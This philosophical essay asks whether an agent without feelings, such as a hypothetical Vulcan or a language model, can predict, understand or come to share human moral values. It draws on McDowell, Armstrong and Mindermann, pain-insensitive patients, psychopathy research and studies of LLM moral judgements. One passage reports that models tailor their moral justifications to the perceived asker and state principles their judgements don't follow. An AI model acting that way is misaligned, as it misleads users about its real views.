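Words such as "cruel" and "courageous" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe an act and also evaluate it. Non-cognitivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs, often treat a thick concept as a description with an attitude attached. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, discusses Allan Gibbard's example of a tribe called the Kumi, who use the word "gopa" for killing an outsider in the face of danger, and glory in such acts. A visitor could learn which acts are gopa while finding all of them horrible.

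In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell doubted that every value word works like this. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease a sensitive person or leave someone off a guest list, but a doctor who causes pain by putting a needle in a patient's spine isn't being cruel. Cruelty may be the only thing the cruel acts share that the doctor's act lacks. If so, an outsider who had memorised a list of cruel acts would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

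McDowell's outsider fails because he tries to predict how people will use a word without "even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) takes this passage as the source of the argument. McDowell doesn't claim that the outsider has to share the insiders' attitude. If McDowell is right, predicting new cases requires understanding the insiders' point of view but not valuing what they value, so an agent without feelings would fail only if it also lacked that understanding.

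R. M. Hare replied that a hard-bitten person who didn't admire kindness could still predict whom others would call kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a purely descriptive meaning for such a person to learn, which McDowell denies. Another problem with the example is that a hard-bitten person has probably been grateful for a favour at some time, so he isn't much of an outsider.

Croom defends McDowell using the example of the word "courageous". We might define it as showing strength and determination in the face of conflict, but a man who slapped crying babies so that he could read in peace would meet this definition. Croom thinks we can exclude him only by evaluating what he did. But an outsider could add to the definition that the act must serve a purpose the insiders consider worthwhile, and could learn what they consider worthwhile without agreeing with them.

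Simon Blackburn answered McDowell in *Reply* (1981) by comparing values with comedy. Funny things may have nothing in common except that they amuse us, and it isn't surprising if a reaction groups things in a way that no other description captures. So even if the outsider can't predict how people will use "cruel", the word could still express a reaction rather than describe a moral fact. But the comparison is less reassuring about communication between unlike minds, because someone who doesn't react to cruelty may find it hard to tell what others will call cruel, just as someone with no sense of humour may find it hard to tell which new jokes will work.

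Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern for the outsider to find. We may judge that breaking a promise was wrong, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that it led to many more deaths. Each time, we respond to new facts about the act. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson and his colleagues think the best explanation is that people have picked up a pattern in the facts, though it may be very complicated and nobody may be able to state it.

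In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could hardly learn a pattern too complicated to state. This objection now looks weaker, because language models learn enormously complicated patterns that nobody can write down. But an outsider who lacks the relevant feelings might still need far more examples to find the same pattern. A child who is upset when teased, for instance, has help in learning what "cruel" means, because her own reaction marks many of the cases for her.

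Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that the same difficulty arises for words that aren't value words. We may also be unable to say what all painful experiences, or even all horses, have in common without using "painful" or "horse". If so, an outsider's trouble with "cruel" isn't by itself evidence that he lacks a moral sensibility.

### Disagreeing or talking past each other

Suppose the outsider has learned the insiders' words and calls something bad that they call good. The two sides may disagree, or they may just mean different things by "good". Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. When its people say "water" they mean that liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "this isn't water" isn't contradicting them.

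Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991) to argue against realists who thought that "good" refers to whatever property normally causes people to use the word, as "water" refers to H₂O. Suppose that this property concerns the consequences of actions on Earth and duties on Moral Twin Earth, because Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. A man promises a dying friend to spend some money on a memorial, then gives it to a hospital instead. Earthlings say he did right, and Twin Earthlings say he did wrong. The realist theory implies that the two groups don't disagree, since they are talking about different properties, but Horgan and Timmons think they obviously do.

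Janice Dowell (2016) objected that our intuitions about an imaginary language are poor evidence of what its words mean. Other philosophers have pointed out that people can disagree even when they use a word differently. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) argue that such people may be disputing how everyone should use the word. The two groups would also have something to dispute if they had to decide together what to do with the money.

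Horgan and Timmons's verdict is plausible because both groups use "right" to decide what to do. A society of Vulcans could disagree with us in the same way, because their judgements also guide their actions. But an agent that used "good" only as a label for whatever humans approve of could be wrong about what we approve of without disagreeing with us about what is good.

### What behaviour leaves open

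Without a common language, an observer might try to infer an agent's values from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine those values, however much of it the observer sees.

They describe an agent using a reward function R, which says how much each action is worth to it in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is what the agent does in every situation, a planner and a reward function fit the agent when

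p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman always takes cake when someone offers her cake or fruit. At least three explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Value of cake | Value of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | She takes what is worth most to her. | 1 | 0 |
| Fruit | She takes what is worth least to her. | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | She takes cake, whatever anything is worth to her. | 0 | 0 |

Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. If she walks two miles to a bakery, the first explanation is that she wants cake enough to walk that far, and the second is that she reliably does what is worst for her. All three explanations still fit even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. He could therefore predict her perfectly without knowing what she values.

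If he wants to help her, it matters which explanation is right. Suppose her favourite food is worth 1 to her and the other −1, so serving the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever she prefers. Without further assumptions, no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller expected loss than this, which is half the largest possible loss.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so they are about equally simple. A realistic explanation, such as that she wants to eat less sugar but gives in when she is tired, would be longer because it would have to specify how tired. People's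 biases involve many such details. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. So a preference for simplicity could favour a silly explanation over the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only argue informally that the realistic ones are more complicated.

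The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which values are likely and what counts as choosing well. He might assume that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy, and that regret is a sign of a mistake. If the woman eats her cake cheerfully and orders another slice, she probably wants cake. If she looks miserable afterwards and asks her husband to hide the cake tin, she probably wants to eat fruit and has trouble doing it. If she turns out to take whatever is on the left, and the cake was always there, she may not care about either. Without the assumptions, her misery and her request are just more behaviour that all three kinds of explanation can fit.

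People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn by observation. These assumptions probably come from shared psychology. When a woman sees a friend wince at a mouthful of food, she can tell without a theory that it tastes bad, because she winces at bad food herself. The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

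The result is about behaviour, so an observer who could also look inside the agent might do better, but would still have to decide which internal states counted as its values. In Berridge's rats, wanting and liking can occur separately, and we can't determine from a brain scan which of them reflects what the rat values. The result also doesn't show that an interpreter has to feel anything. A programmer could give an unfeeling machine the assumption that wincing is a bad sign. Humans have an advantage because they don't need anyone to write such assumptions down for them.

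### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt physical pain, so studying them can test whether someone can understand a bad feeling without having had it. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) compared 12 of them with healthy people. The patients rated the pain in verbally described situations about as high as healthy people did, and recognised pain in facial expressions about as well. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody showed pain, their ratings were lower than healthy people's and varied more. Patients with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, while empathy and pain ratings weren't closely related in healthy people.

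The patients could therefore judge others' pain quite well from a description or from its effect on a person's face. They did worse when they only saw the injury happen, where healthy people could draw on memories of their own injuries. The link with empathy suggests that patients who were easily moved by others' emotions could partly make up for the missing experience.

Danziger and colleagues then scanned patients' brains in a 2009 study. *Walking a fine line* reports that seeing someone else in pain activated the anterior insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex, regions involved in emotion, in both patients and healthy people. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that images of bodily damage also distress these patients. The same paper reports that people born without a limb seem to understand pain in that limb by inference, for example by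 thinking about what others have gone through.

This is good evidence that people can care about a kind of suffering they have never had. A patient who is distressed by someone's broken leg and wants the pain to stop has achieved the third kind of success, at least for other people's pain. But these patients feel fear, grief and disappointment, so they can understand that pain is bad by comparing it with other bad feelings. An agent with no affect would have nothing to compare it with. The patients have also spent their lives among people who feel pain and tell them about it.

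### Knowing the rules without caring

People with strong psychopathic traits respond less to other people's distress, though they have feelings of their own. In a 1995 study, James Blair tested whether this affected their grasp of moral rules, using a task that *Psychopaths and blame* describes. Children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients from secure hospitals, and found that the psychopaths didn't make this distinction reliably. Surprisingly, they tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, whatever an authority said. They may have been unable to tell the two kinds of rule apart, or they may have condemned everything in order to seem reformed.

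Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this second possibility in a study of 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners how many acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, so nobody could look good by condemning them all. Intelligence and some individual psychopathic traits predicted how well the prisoners picked out those acts, but overall psychopathy scores didn't. This failure to replicate Blair's result suggests that most people with psychopathic traits can tell which acts others consider morally wrong.

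People with psychopathic traits may have trouble judging only particular kinds of harm. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, separated the two harms, which earlier studies had mixed together. In three studies, psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening others, but hardly affected their judgements about physically hurting them. This fits the idea that someone who is insensitive to a feeling in others finds it harder to see what is wrong with causing it. The difference may also help explain why studies of psychopathy and moral judgement often disagree. *Rational, emotional, or both?* offers another explanation, that different psychopathic traits affect moral decisions in opposite ways.

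When people are asked what is wrong, they may give their own opinion or predict other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that separated the two by asking some American participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

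People with psychopathy mostly succeed in predicting moral judgements, but their understanding seems patchy. Judging by their behaviour, many don't come to value other people's safety, although they must have heard the arguments for it many times. That is some evidence that argument isn't enough when the usual feelings are weak. However, psychopathy also involves impulsiveness and a taste for risk, which a Vulcan would lack and which could lead someone to ignore values he holds.

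### Language models that predict moral judgements

Language models are the closest thing we have to McDowell's outsider, though they may not be free of affect. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that a 2023 study found a correlation of 0.95 between human ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, then a leading model. This is very high, but a model can get a high correlation by separating terrible acts from harmless ones, even if it does badly on close calls. The scenarios also came from earlier studies, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

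*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tests whether models can apply what they have learned to new cases by making small changes to a scenario's wording that greatly change its meaning. The models included Centaur, which researchers had trained on ten million human responses from 160 experiments. After the changes, the models' answers differed noticeably from people's. McDowell would expect this sort of mistake from someone who had learned a list of cruel acts without seeing why they were cruel.

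Larger models seem to do better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance D between a model's preferences and people's shrank with the model's size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models.

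A model can match the average person without knowing what different people value. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with moral surveys from many countries. One version of Google's Gemma agreed strongly with local opinion in many of those countries, while some large Llama models had correlations near or below zero. People also disagree about individual cases. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison that found models better than people at spotting moral values in texts. That comparison used strict majority votes to decide the right answers, which removed the more ambiguous texts.

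Models may also misjudge how feelings affect people's judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that inducing positive emotions made them rate actions as more acceptable, while inducing negative emotions made them rate actions as less acceptable. The effect reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no judgements, but human participants didn't show the same shifts. More capable models were less susceptible. The models may have learned from human writing that good feelings go with approval, and applied this to cases where people don't.

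These studies show that models can often predict human moral judgements, but they make some mistakes that a person with ordinary feelings might avoid. There is also some evidence of understanding. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people rated a model's moral explanations and advice as at least as good as a professional ethicist's. A model could learn to write convincing explanations by imitation. But if it could also apply them correctly to new cases, including reworded ones, it would be hard to say what else understanding requires, except perhaps having had the feelings.

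It is harder to tell whether models have come to share the values, because most of these studies asked them for moral judgements rather than predictions. A model that agrees with people may be reporting its own view or guessing theirs. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models relied on different moral considerations from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grew as the models became more capable. More capable models are probably better at guessing what people think, so this suggests that their answers aren't just guesses. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also reports that models adapt their moral justifications to who they think is asking, and that their judgements about particular cases don't always fit the principles they state. This is a reason to doubt that they hold the values they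 express, just as we would doubt that a person valued honesty if she praised it only to people who seemed to like it.

### Coming to value something by argument

Most people don't come to value things by argument alone. A birdwatcher could explain the appeal of rare warblers to her husband for years without effect, and then he might start to care when he found one himself. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often work towards a value before they can fully appreciate it. A student may take a music course because she suspects classical music has something in it that she can't yet hear. Her reasons for taking the course are incomplete, and she expects to understand them better once she enjoys the music.

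An agent without affect can't learn to enjoy music, so it would have to acquire new values another way. If Hume was right that reason can't supply a final goal, an argument has to start from something the agent already values. A Vulcan who judges her own research important might find no relevant difference between her projects and a human's. If she is built so that her judgements motivate her, this could lead her to help the human with his projects for his sake. But an agent that valued only the number of radios switched on could follow the same argument without finding anything in it to care about.

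The Vulcan might also accept other people's word. She has never felt pain, but billions of people say it is bad, and she could treat them as experts. She could then adopt a policy of preventing pain and keep to it even when doing so left her worse off. On Bratman's account she would value the absence of pain, but on Scheffler's she wouldn't, because she would feel nothing when she failed.

If she didn't understand why pain was bad, she would also make mistakes, such as trying to stop a runner from finishing a marathon or taking the chillies out of someone's curry. She could correct these mistakes by learning when people welcome pain and when they don't, much as a language model learns from examples. The runner could explain that the pain is part of what makes finishing an achievement. A Vulcan scientist who has spent years on a difficult problem might understand that quite well, but she would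 find it harder to understand why someone enjoys a painfully hot curry.
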